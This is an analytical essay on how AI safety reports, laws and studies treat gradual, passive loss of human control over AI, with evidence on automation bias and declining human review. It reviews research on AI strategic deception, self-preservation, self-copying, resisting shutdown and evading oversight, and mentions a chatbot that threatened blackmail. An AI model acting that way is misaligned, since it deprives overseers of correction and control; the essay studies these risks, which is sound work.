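The new chapter is mostly about individuals, though. It explains autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which requires values and motives that are really one's own, the freedom and ability to act on them, and enough understanding to make and carry out plans. It then discusses how AI might weaken these. Two of its topics, declining skills and automation bias, matter for a slow handover of control. It also covers emotional dependence on chatbots, mental health and the quality of information. Someone who comes to depend on an AI companion may lose autonomy without any change in society's control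 over AI.

The reverse can happen too. The manager of the benefits office looks at the error rates, sees that the AI does better than her staff and decides for herself to stop the reviews. The ministry cuts the budget just as deliberately, and the caseworkers retire because they are old enough. Everyone involved may have kept their autonomy, but the country still ends up unable to work out a claim. A chapter about individual autonomy could explain why a caseworker loses skill, but not why nobody hired a new one.

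The glossary's concept of collective autonomy would have fitted better. The glossary defines it as a group's capacity to form and act on shared beliefs, values and goals, with meaningful options for influencing its circumstances. A city that wants to take its benefits decisions back from AI but can't is short of this kind of autonomy.

The chapter considers society as a whole near the end, in its discussion of evidence gaps. It mentions an argument that people with weaker decision-making skills may become worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, which could make institutions less accountable. For this it cites *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues on how small steps in AI development could add up to an existential risk. It also cites Kasirzadeh for the possibility that small losses of autonomy accumulate until they cross a threshold. The chapter calls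 these possibilities "highly speculative" and notes that researchers lack methods for measuring them.

The writing group knew these arguments well. Its members included Kasirzadeh and two of the six people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. Unfamiliarity with the subject can therefore hardly explain why the passage is so short. Their membership does not show who wrote the passage or what anyone proposed for it.

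The labour chapter still doesn't argue that people who lose their economic role may also lose influence over AI. It cites Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* in a passage on how hard it is to predict whether an AI system will replace workers or help them, but leaves out his argument about bargaining power.

The separate chapter on human autonomy adds a discussion of remedies. Organisations could make people more accountable for their decisions, design software that keeps them mentally engaged, or run "reliance drills" to find out whether employees depend too much on AI.

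The chapter also gives a reason why the manager might not bother. People delegate work to AI because it is convenient, and making them do it unaided gives up some of that benefit. The office would have to pay for hours of slow work from a budget that the ministry based on a city that does no drills.

### What the laws would catch

By late 2025, the term "loss of control" also appeared in law. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared several legal texts and found that they use the term differently. A passive case like the benefits office would probably fall outside all of these texts, but not always for the same reason.

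The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies follow the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess and reduce. The Code is not binding, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several others have signed it. Its definition of loss of control is in one respect easier for passive cases to meet than those in the safety reports. According to Stix and colleagues, it does not necessarily imply that people can't regain control. A city that relied on AI for casework might therefore still meet the definition even if it could retrain its caseworkers in two years.

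The difficulty is that the AI Act, as quoted in the 2026 report, requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The benefits office needed only a model that was a little better than its staff and much cheaper, not one with high-impact capabilities. The duty also falls on the company that makes the model, which has no way of knowing how many caseworkers a city still employs. The Code would very probably not cover this case. It might come closer to doing so if one very capable model ran most of a country's offices, since the developer could at least see how widely people used it.

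California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI have to identify, respond to and report. An incident normally happens at a particular time, but the benefits office loses control over several years. The reviews stop one year, the budget shrinks the next, and then the last person who can work out a claim leaves. No one would think to report these changes to the state, and the developer isn't there to see them. If the AI later failed and people came to harm, the failure might be reportable, but the city would have lost control years earlier. A law based on incidents is therefore unlikely to cover a purely passive case before the AI fails.

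We can test a third text more closely, because Stix and colleagues quote its definition in full. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the US Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control, among other things. The bill lists seven kinds of behaviour that count. An AI system might:

- act against its instructions or programming
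- deviate from rules that people have set
- change its operating rules or safety limits without permission
- operate beyond the scope that its designers or operators intended
- pursue goals that they did not intend
- get around oversight or resist shutdown
- behave unpredictably in some other way that harms humanity.

All seven describe something the AI does, and the AI at the benefits office, acting on the city's instructions, does none of them, except possibly operating beyond its intended scope. If the developer designed the system to advise caseworkers and the city let it decide alone, the system would exceed the scope its designers intended but not the scope its operators intended. The bill's wording is "designers or operators", so a lawyer could argue either that this counts or that it doesn't.

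Read literally, the bill's definition of loss of control also covers very minor failures, such as a chatbot answering in French after its user asked for German, because the chatbot has acted against its instructions. The definition doesn't cover a country being unable to run its own benefits system.

Lawmakers may have had a practical reason for concentrating on what AI does. A developer can test a model for deception before releasing it, and a regulator can fine a developer that doesn't. It is much harder to say whom the law should address in the case of the benefits office, because the manager and the neighbouring city both made reasonable decisions. The ministry could order every office to keep a few trained caseworkers, but that staffing rule would be out of place in a law on AI developers and might fit better in a law on public services.

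### The case that falls between the categories

Stix and colleagues work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, and Stix was in the writing group of the 2026 safety report. They object that existing definitions of loss of control are inconsistent, which could lead people to raise the alarm over trivial events until nobody listens, and to miss real early warnings. Some definitions require AI that is smarter than humans, while others require only a "sufficiently capable" machine. Some refer to control and others to oversight. Even the definitions in the 2025 safety report and the EU Code, both products of large consultations, differ in which outcomes they cover and how soon those outcomes are expected.

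Other industries also use "loss of control" to mean different things. It can mean that a car turns away from the driver's intended path or, in cybersecurity, that someone has obtained personal data.

Their alternative is to sort events by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature, using economic impact as a stand-in for both, and divided loss of control into three degrees:

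- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, as when humanity dies out.

The benefits office has no obvious place on this scale, because its dependence on AI is nearly harmless for ten years but very hard to undo. The payments mostly arrive and are mostly right, so the harm is as small as in a deviation. But a deviation is easy to contain, and this dependence isn't, because the office can't easily replace a generation of caseworkers. It isn't bounded loss of control either, at least until the AI fails and rents go unpaid. The scale measures harm, and in a passive case people may lose control long before they suffer any.

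The playbook explicitly leaves out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". It does describe something close to a slow handover, which it calls a "state of vulnerability". Economic and strategic pressure leads people to use AI in more important places and give it wider permissions, until it has enough access and ability to cause loss of control if misalignment or an ordinary malfunction sets it off. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach this state, and that people will then have to keep preventing such a trigger indefinitely. They treat the handover as a precondition for loss of control. Someone who worries about passive loss would say that people who can no longer manage without AI have already lost control, even if nothing triggers a failure.

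The playbook recommends limiting where people deploy AI, what it can access and what it may do. One of its rules is the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions it needs for its task. This protects well against an AI that might misuse its access, but it would have done little for the benefits office, where the AI needed permission to assess claims and used only that permission. The advice to weigh the risks of reduced human oversight before widening an AI's permissions is more helpful, since the manager could have asked what she would lose by dropping the reviews.

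The December 2025 paper that applied STAMP and STPA to loss of control had a more promising starting point. STPA is a safety engineering method that examines how people, machines and their surroundings interact, as well as which parts break. It can find a hazard in a system where every component works as designed, as an engineer would need to do at the benefits office. The paper also kept the label "passive", so it at least has a name for this case.

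### An evidence review without the passive cases

The most thorough attempt to weigh the evidence, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, covers only unintentional active loss of control. Its six authors examined 19 studies of eight properties that might help an AI seek power, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and copying itself. For each study, three of them independently judged whether it measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They settled differences by majority vote.

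They concluded overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, and they warn against reading the phrase as a low probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support. The two studies of AI copying itself had conflicting results, and on balance the evidence was against situational awareness. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. They describe the AI systems studied, none newer than mid-2025, as one generation behind the most capable ones.

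The review's definition of loss of control also excludes passive cases. It takes the developer's point of view, so control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. At the benefits office, the developer still has control even though the city does not, because the developer could send an update tomorrow that changes how the AI treats people with irregular incomes.

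The definition builds on work by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguishes four kinds of control. They range from an AI that follows orders literally to one that acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for orders, which he calls delegated control. According to the review, Yampolskiy argues that delegating decisions completely would itself be a way to lose control. The review excludes delegated control on the grounds that it raises different safety problems, and lists the exclusion of "passive and delegated" pathways among its limitations.

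The review does not rate passive loss of control. That is fair, but a regulator could mistake the missing rating for a lack of evidence. The review advises regulators with limited resources to match their attention to the evidence and not to neglect risks that have stronger support. It also recommends adjusting the standard of evidence for risks with complicated causes, which tend to look less well supported even when they are equally dangerous. This applies to passive loss of control, whose causes are very complicated.

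Passive loss of control should be easier to study than active loss in one way. According to the paper, realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to carry out responsibly, because nobody should release a power-seeking AI to see what happens. Testing whether benefits office staff can still work out a claim does not raise this problem.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus, which sets out priorities for AI safety research, moved in the other direction. According to Stix and colleagues, the 2025 edition defined loss of control as scenarios in which "advanced AI systems such as AGI" come to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, uses nearly the same definition but omits "such as AGI". The omission makes the definition a little easier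 to apply to gradual loss of control, because people can become dependent on AI that is far below human level at most tasks.

The 2026 Singapore edition also says that loss of control could come about through "gradual, systemic changes" in which AI systems gain more and more economic, cultural and governmental influence. It cites *Gradual Disempowerment* for this in its section on assessing loss of control. It describes research on systemic loss of control as one of the developments since the previous edition. The 2026 safety report had cited the same paper five months earlier, in a chapter on autonomy, under gaps in the evidence.

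The section is less helpful on how to assess the slow pathway. It suggests making assessment more concrete by tracking early signs of danger, but its examples are all things an AI does: copying itself, spreading, resisting shutdown or improving the software around it. To assess a gradual change in who runs the economy or the government, researchers would have to track other figures, such as the share of AI decisions that a person still reviews, or how many weeks an office would need to do the work without AI. Staff at the benefits office could have recorded both figures in a spreadsheet every year.

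## Evidence on whether people keep overseeing the AI systems they delegate to

Researchers studying how people oversee AI in hospitals, software companies and chatbot conversations have found several of the changes that the January 2025 report describes under passive loss of control. People accept wrong advice, review a smaller share of AI's work and may lose some of their skill. There is much less evidence on whether people can reverse these changes, but some of it suggests they can.

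### Why people stop checking

The 2025 report bases its concern about passive loss of control partly on two reviews of research into automation bias. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies, with a focus on healthcare. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2022) reviewed 138 experiments from many fields on how people interact with machines.

People who rely on a machine's advice can act on a false alarm, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a 2020 working paper that preceded their article, Chugunova and Sele describe such mistakes among pilots, air traffic controllers and doctors. Even good writers missed spelling errors when they used a spellchecker. People who have several things to do give the machine less attention than their other tasks, and they make more of these mistakes when the work is complicated or time is short. General carelessness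 does not seem to be the cause. A caseworker with forty claims to review will probably look hardest at the ones the AI has marked as doubtful.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the effect can be. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

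| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The AI was simulated, and 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong, which is probably more than a hospital would accept. The suggestions imitated a narrow medical tool, whereas the safety reports cover only general-purpose AI. However, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed the same bias when using a large language model for diagnosis.

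More accurate AI may make automation bias worse. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, people over-rely more on highly accurate systems and are then less able to notice a failure. Suppose an AI at a benefits office gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong and caseworkers catch half of the mistakes, leaving 50 wrong payments. A better AI gets only 10 claims wrong, but the caseworkers catch none of them. Claimants are better off, but a manager who counts only wrong payments would not see that human oversight has stopped working.

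It is unclear how well people can correct automation bias. Goddard and colleagues list several measures that may reduce it, including training, reminding users of their accountability, and displaying the system's confidence level. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* gives a more pessimistic view of countermeasures. In some experiments, people followed wrong advice even after opening information that would have shown it was wrong. Requiring officials to consult the file before approving a decision might therefore achieve less than supporters of such a rule expect.

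### When people refuse good advice

Chugunova and Sele also found plenty of evidence of the opposite behaviour, which the 2025 report does not mention in its paragraph on passive loss of control. In one well-known series of experiments, participants could either forecast outcomes such as the future success of MBA graduates themselves or leave the forecasts to an algorithm. They knew the algorithm had made some mistakes, and they tended to choose themselves even though it still did better than they did. Managers at a clothing retailer often rejected a system's advice on when to cut prices. In other experiments, people resisted using an AI health provider even when the researchers described it as more accurate than a human one.

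People also withdraw trust they have already given. In one experiment, participants who received bad advice cut their use of a machine's advice more than their use of a person's. This small reversal of delegation was easy because they could still do the task themselves, which is no longer true at the benefits office.

Chugunova and Sele suggest that the two kinds of behaviour depend on who has the final say. People dislike completely handing over a decision, especially a moral one, but they welcome advice on a decision that remains theirs. In one study, participants used a forecasting algorithm more when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Chugunova and Sele point out that few studies directly support this explanation.

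If they are right, the public might well object to an AI that decides benefit claims alone, but might not object to one that advises a caseworker, even if she approves everything it recommends. The aversion to machines would then protect people against an open transfer of authority to AI, but not against officials keeping their authority and no longer using it.

### Doctors who work without AI again

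Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether doctors lost skill after four centres in Poland started using AI to spot adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, doctors at the same centres found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients who had colonoscopies without AI.

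The study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to colonoscopies with or without AI, so the AI may not have caused the drop. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from those in the earlier one. The doctors were also busier, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

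Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time to lose a skill that takes years to acquire. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark a growth, in which case they might recover within weeks. If they had really become worse at recognising adenomas, recovery could take much longer. The study measured how well they did without AI but not how quickly they recovered.

These findings somewhat support the idea that people become worse at a task after they start sharing it with AI, a concern that the 2026 report discusses under human autonomy. They don't show whether the doctors had stopped checking the AI's suggestions. They also have little bearing on the main problem at the benefits office, where experienced caseworkers retired and nobody trained replacements. To investigate that problem, researchers would have to study people who learned the job with AI from the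 start.

### More code than people can read

The best evidence that AI can produce work faster than people can review it comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague usually reads before it becomes part of the product.

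The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then it labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while about half continued to get approval from a person without a comment.

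Suppose the company had 1,000 pull requests a month at first, and people reviewed 890 of them and left 110 unreviewed. With 3,100 pull requests and a review rate of 68 percent, people review 2,108 and leave 992 unreviewed. The number of unreviewed pull requests has grown ninefold, even though people are reviewing more than twice as many as before.

Misplaced trust in AI does not seem to explain this. He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the new target, people were about as likely to review the AI-authored ones, wrote about 9 percent more comments on them and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first review to approval. They seem to have looked at AI's code at least as carefully as other code, but there was too much of it. Similarly, an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, summarised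 in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers did not explicitly review most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI before closing them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for much of it.

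Less human review did not visibly damage the software at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix bugs than to add features soon after AI-authored changes. But these measures would not detect security flaws, rare failures or code that slowly becomes impossible to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse, and they warn that the company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit how much its developers used it.

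This is strong evidence that, at least in software, an organisation can let human review decline because reviewers can't keep up. It is not evidence that the company could no longer regain control. To get back to 89 percent in the example above, people would have to review about 650 more pull requests a month, which is 31 percent more than they review now. The company could hire reviewers or accept fewer changes. Both would cost money, but neither requires a skill the company has lost. Going back might be much harder if nobody had read most of the code for ten years.

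### Users who let Claude decide

People can also hand over judgement in their private lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025. The four researchers work at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, and two of them also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models sort and rate the conversations. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

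Researchers looked for conversations with Claude that might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on their personal values. For example, some users asked what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent Claude's text word for word, and came back for the next message. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common of the severe types, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent).

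Most of these figures measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted a message and wrote that "it wasn't me". About one in 5,600 conversations (0.018 percent) showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. The true rate is probably higher, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

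About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms. The study found the lowest rate, less than 1 percent, in software development, which was also the most common use of Claude, at about 40 percent of all conversations.

This does not mean that people check Claude's code carefully, because the study did not measure that. Its definition of losing power also excludes a loss of skill, unless the skill is needed to see the world accurately or act on one's values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By that definition, a caseworker who forgets how to work out a claim has not necessarily lost any power, even if the country needs her skill to check the AI.

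In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. Their share also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although this may reflect a change in who chose to give feedback. These reactions are relevant to passive loss of control because, if people like AI deciding for them, they are unlikely to ask for the decisions back, and a developer that trains AI on their approval could strengthen the habit of delegating.

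Some people let AI make personal decisions for them and rarely argue with it. A study of consumer chats can't show whether judges, ministers or managers do the same with public decisions.

### Delegation inside an AI company

Anthropic has reported giving Claude a growing share of its own work, though people still supervise that work. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February.

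Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. It also sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in appearing to get a lot of use out of it. But the share of AI-written code is plausible, since He and colleagues found a similar share at a company that doesn't develop Claude.

The figures show that a company in a highly competitive industry can delegate a large part of its work within months, but not that competition was the reason. Anthropic might have done the same without rivals, simply because Claude was useful. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare companies that face different levels of competition.

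He and colleagues offer some evidence on pressure from managers, which may itself come from competition. They note that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. At the company they studied, an order to double productivity led many developers to start using a new AI tool, but output barely changed when the order came. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they began to use AI and kept rising as they used it more. People may therefore start delegating because of pressure and continue because the tools are useful. In that case, less competition would slow the handover without necessarily stopping it.

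The share of code that Claude writes is also weak evidence about oversight, because the published percentage is the same whether or not engineers review the code. Engineers who read and understand all of it may have as much control as before, but those who approve it unread have given up much of their control. The share of merged code that a person had read would be more informative.

### From individuals to a whole society

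In the studies, people checked AI systems less, gave them more work, and sometimes did worse without them. For a society to lose control passively, people would also have to become unable to take decisions back when they wanted to. Individual lapses don't necessarily lead to that, because organisations have long had ways to cope with unreliable people. For example, a hospital can ask a second radiologist to check the first one's work, and a court can overturn an official's decision.

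These safeguards become weaker when everyone relies on the same AI. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were wrong 54.5 percent of the time when the suggested rating was wrong. If two of them saw the same wrong suggestion and otherwise judged independently, both would be wrong about 30 percent of the time. A second reader who had not seen the suggestion would be a better check, if the hospital still had someone who could read mammograms without help.

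Sharma and colleagues suggest another way individual reliance could affect society. They argue that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If these teams outcompete people working without AI because they are more efficient or capable, but their work does not reflect human values, more and more of the economy and culture may drift away from what people value. The hypothesis is reasonable, but their data cover single conversations and can't show whether some people's work outcompeted others'.

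Society could also notice failures and respond. The experiments on trust suggest that people quickly lose trust in a machine after seeing it make mistakes, so a visible failure at one benefits office might lead other cities to bring back human reviews while they still had caseworkers. This is less likely to help where failures are rare or hard to see. Users in the Claude study often liked the conversations that could harm them, and the software company's main measure of success did not reflect the decline in human review.

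Incidents in 2026 in which AI systems broke through limits people had set supplied evidence on active loss of control. None of the studies of passive oversight describes an organisation that tried to take decisions back from AI and failed. These studies also cover short periods. The study by He and colleagues followed developers for 28 months, and the one by Budzyń and colleagues compared two three-month periods. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nobody could yet have followed an office through ten years of dependence on this kind of AI.

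## What the consensus format did to slow-failure ideas

The two reports gave slow-failure ideas little space and spread them over several chapters, but also gave them a name that governments could use. This is visible in the text. It is harder to show that the search for consensus caused it, because the panel of national experts could comment on the wording but not decide it.

### Who had the last word

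The rules for writing the reports are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short list of principles and procedures that came out in February 2024. According to the UK government, the principles drew on similar initiatives such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The text goes through five stages:

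1. The Chair picks the writers, who draft the text.
2. Senior advisers, whom the Chair also picks, guide the writers.
3. The Expert Advisory Panel meets at least twice and comments on drafts. The secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the changes.
4. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to agreement. If they fail, the Chair decides.
5. The panel sees a near-final version. Members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

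The UK government (2025) confirmed that the full report followed the same procedures.

Suppose a writer drafts the sentence "Some governments are losing control of benefit decisions to AI." One panel member replies that no study shows this, and another is sure that it isn't happening in his country. The writer changes "are losing" to "could lose", and both accept it. The sentence is now easier to defend, but readers no longer learn that the process may have begun. The interim report's remark that automating public decisions "might elevate concerns" may have come from such an exchange, or the writer may have been cautious from the start.

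Consensus was therefore an aim and not a requirement. Bengio could have kept the paragraph on passive loss of control, or expanded it, even if all 33 members of the 2025 panel had objected. In practice, a Chair who often overruled the panel would probably have lost the interest of the governments that nominated its members, so the panel had influence even without a vote.

The rules on content left room to discuss slow loss of control. They require the writers to consider social and economic as well as technical evidence, and to explain where and why experts disagree. They also allow high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed. But they define the reports as syntheses of scientific literature, which puts a subject with little literature at a disadvantage.

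### The objections from Ireland

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* has a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the panel member for Ireland. His first objection was that the tone was too negative. He accepted that the text describes the future of AI as open, but thought the language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever people did, and that policymakers might then take less notice.

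In his second entry, Seoighe asked that future editions assess how generative AI affects society, including education, the information people rely on and democratic processes. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments that organisations would carry out before developing or deploying AI, and called their absence a significant omission.

The two entries have opposite implications for slow-failure ideas. A more hopeful tone would leave less room for accounts in which people grow richer but lose the ability to change course, because these are among the bleaker accounts in the field. A chapter on democracy, however, would have been a natural place to discuss who decides what AI does.

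Human rights assessments might not have caught the problem at the benefits office. Before the office deployed its AI, an assessor would have found caseworkers reviewing every claim and would probably have approved the plan. The manager dropped the reviews later, so somebody would have had to repeat the assessment every few years to notice.

The table of contents of the *International AI Safety Report* lists no page of differing views, although the procedures also allow such views to appear in footnotes. The full report does open more positively than the interim one, stating that AI helps people and organisations be more effective in most applications. This may have been a response to Seoighe, but the text gives no reason for the change.

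The number of entries on the dissent page is a poor measure of how much the experts disagreed. Only one of the 32 panel members used the page in 2024, yet the contributors wrote in the same report that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". The UK government said the approach deliberately included different views and noted that the report highlights areas of dissent. Most of that dissent appears in the main text, as statements that "some experts" believe one thing and others another.

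The procedures also limited the page to panel members. Christiano and Russell were senior advisers to the interim report and Mazeika was one of its writers, so none of them could have used the page to object that slow failure deserved more space. The lack of such an objection there doesn't show that they were satisfied.

### How the reports used the earlier works

The sections on loss of control cite two of the main slow-failure works from before May 2024, mostly for other points:

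| Work | What the 2024 section uses it for | What the 2025 section uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell's *TASRA* | broad scenarios for losing control; agents that cause catastrophic harm | passive loss of control; the marginalisation or extinction of humanity |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks and colleagues | broad scenarios for losing control; people who want uncontrolled AI | people who want AI to replace humanity; a chatbot that threatened users; paths to catastrophe |
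| Christiano's *What failure looks like* | not among the 33 works the section cites for the first time | not among the 58 works the section cites for the first time |

The 2024 report's paragraph on delegation cites the overview only when it mentions people who want to build uncontrolled agents on purpose. It cites neither the overview nor *TASRA* for the risk of handing decisions to AI. Both works describe competition pushing people to delegate until they can't go back, so they would have supported the paragraph's opening claim more directly than Brynjolfsson's essay about workers and owners.

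The 2025 report moves *TASRA* to the paragraph on passive loss of control, where it is much more relevant, but still does not cite *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* there. It cites the *Overview* elsewhere for a machine learning pioneer's view that people should not resist succession by AI, and for an early chatbot that told a philosophy professor it could blackmail and ruin him. It also cites the *Overview* on how loss of control might lead to catastrophe, which could include the slow version, but the section never mentions enfeeblement.

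The works that the two sections introduce include technical papers bearing Christiano's name, on testing AI agents and on training AI with human feedback, but not his essay. The essay was informal, but the writers did not insist on formal works. The same 2024 section cites an OpenAI web page about ChatGPT plugins, Bengio's written statement to a US Senate forum, and the one-sentence public statement on the risk of extinction. The writers may have thought that *TASRA*, which is newer and more systematic, covered the subject well enough.

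Contributors gave slow failure only a paragraph even though they knew about it. Christiano, Russell and Mazeika could have told their colleagues what these works argue, and the reports cite two of the works.

### Subjects with more research got more space

The 2025 report concentrates on active loss of control and more or less explains why in the caption to its diagram, which states that researchers have paid most attention to active and unintentional scenarios.

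The section on loss of control grew from about three pages in 2024 to about ten in 2025, and nearly all of the extra space went to AI that undermines human control. The 2025 paragraph on passive loss of control had about 120 words, compared with about 110 for the 2024 paragraph on delegation that it replaced. It cites only four of the 58 works that the 2025 section introduces. Passive loss also gets a few other mentions, in the diagram and near the end of the section.

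A review can reasonably give more space to subjects that researchers have studied more. Five pages on passive loss in January 2025 would have been mostly stories like the production web, which a sceptical official could have dismissed. But the number of papers on a danger partly reflects how easy it is to study. A researcher can test a model for deception in a laboratory and publish the result within months, while observing a benefits office lose its skills over ten years would take her the full ten years and require access to the office.

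A review that follows the literature can also influence what researchers write next. Suppose a graduate student who wants to work on loss of control reads the 2025 report. It describes ten dangerous capabilities but has only one paragraph on delegation, so she designs a test for one of the capabilities. If many students do the same, the next edition has even more to review on active loss of control and still very little on passive loss.

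The 2025 format could work against this because it highlights gaps in the evidence. According to Bengio's foreword, the experts restructured the full report for that purpose, and the section on loss of control lists the lack of research on passive scenarios as one of the gaps. The 2024 section had no such list. A student or funder who reads the list learns that a modest study of passive loss of control could add more than another test for deception.

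### One story in several chapters

In the production web scenario, competition makes companies automate, automation makes people dependent, and dependence stops them from turning back. Each step matters because of what it leads to. A reader of the 2025 report would have to piece this sequence together from separate sections on loss of control (starting on page 100), labour (page 110), market concentration (page 123) and competition between developers (page 176).

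The need for agreement may encourage this kind of division, because people can agree on each step of an argument without agreeing on the whole. Suppose an argument has four steps and 80 percent of experts accept each one. If their views on the steps are independent, only 41 percent accept all four. A report that discusses the steps in separate chapters can correctly attribute each one to most experts, whereas a chapter that presented the whole argument would be presenting a minority view. The actual drop would be smaller, because someone who accepts one step is more likely to accept the next.

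Separate chapters have advantages too. A labour minister can find the pages on jobs, and an economist who considers loss of control implausible can check those pages without endorsing anything about AI taking over. Claims that connect two chapters are harder to assess. An economist can judge whether wages will fall, and an AI oversight specialist can judge whether people will keep checking what AI does, but neither is the obvious person to judge whether people who no longer do the work also lose the power to take it back.

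The 2025 section on loss of control refers readers to the discussion of competition. It also mentions the chapter on market concentration, but as an example of how AI could have catastrophic consequences *without* loss of control. If all of a country's hospitals depended on one AI supplier, that would therefore fall outside loss of control. Critch and Russell, or Hendrycks and his colleagues, would see such dependence as a stage on the way to losing control.

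### From a gradual process to a threshold

The slow-failure works describe a gradual loss of control, and Christiano doubted there would ever be a moment when everyone recognised it. Both reports instead define loss of control as a condition that either holds or does not.

A threshold makes it easier for experts to agree. In the benefits office's third year, when the manager has cut the reviews to a sample, ten experts asked how much control the city has lost will probably give ten different answers. But all ten can say no if asked whether the city has lost control with no clear path to regaining it. They can say no again in the sixth year, when nobody reviews anything but the caseworkers still remember how. They may not say yes until the last caseworker has retired, so the city never gets a warning it can act on, even though every answer was correct when they gave it.

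Both reports record agreement of this kind about the AI of their time, although the main text of the 2025 edition limits it to active loss of control. The answer "not yet" is quite informative about AI escaping its operators, because an escape has either happened or not, but it leaves out how far a slow handover of control has gone.

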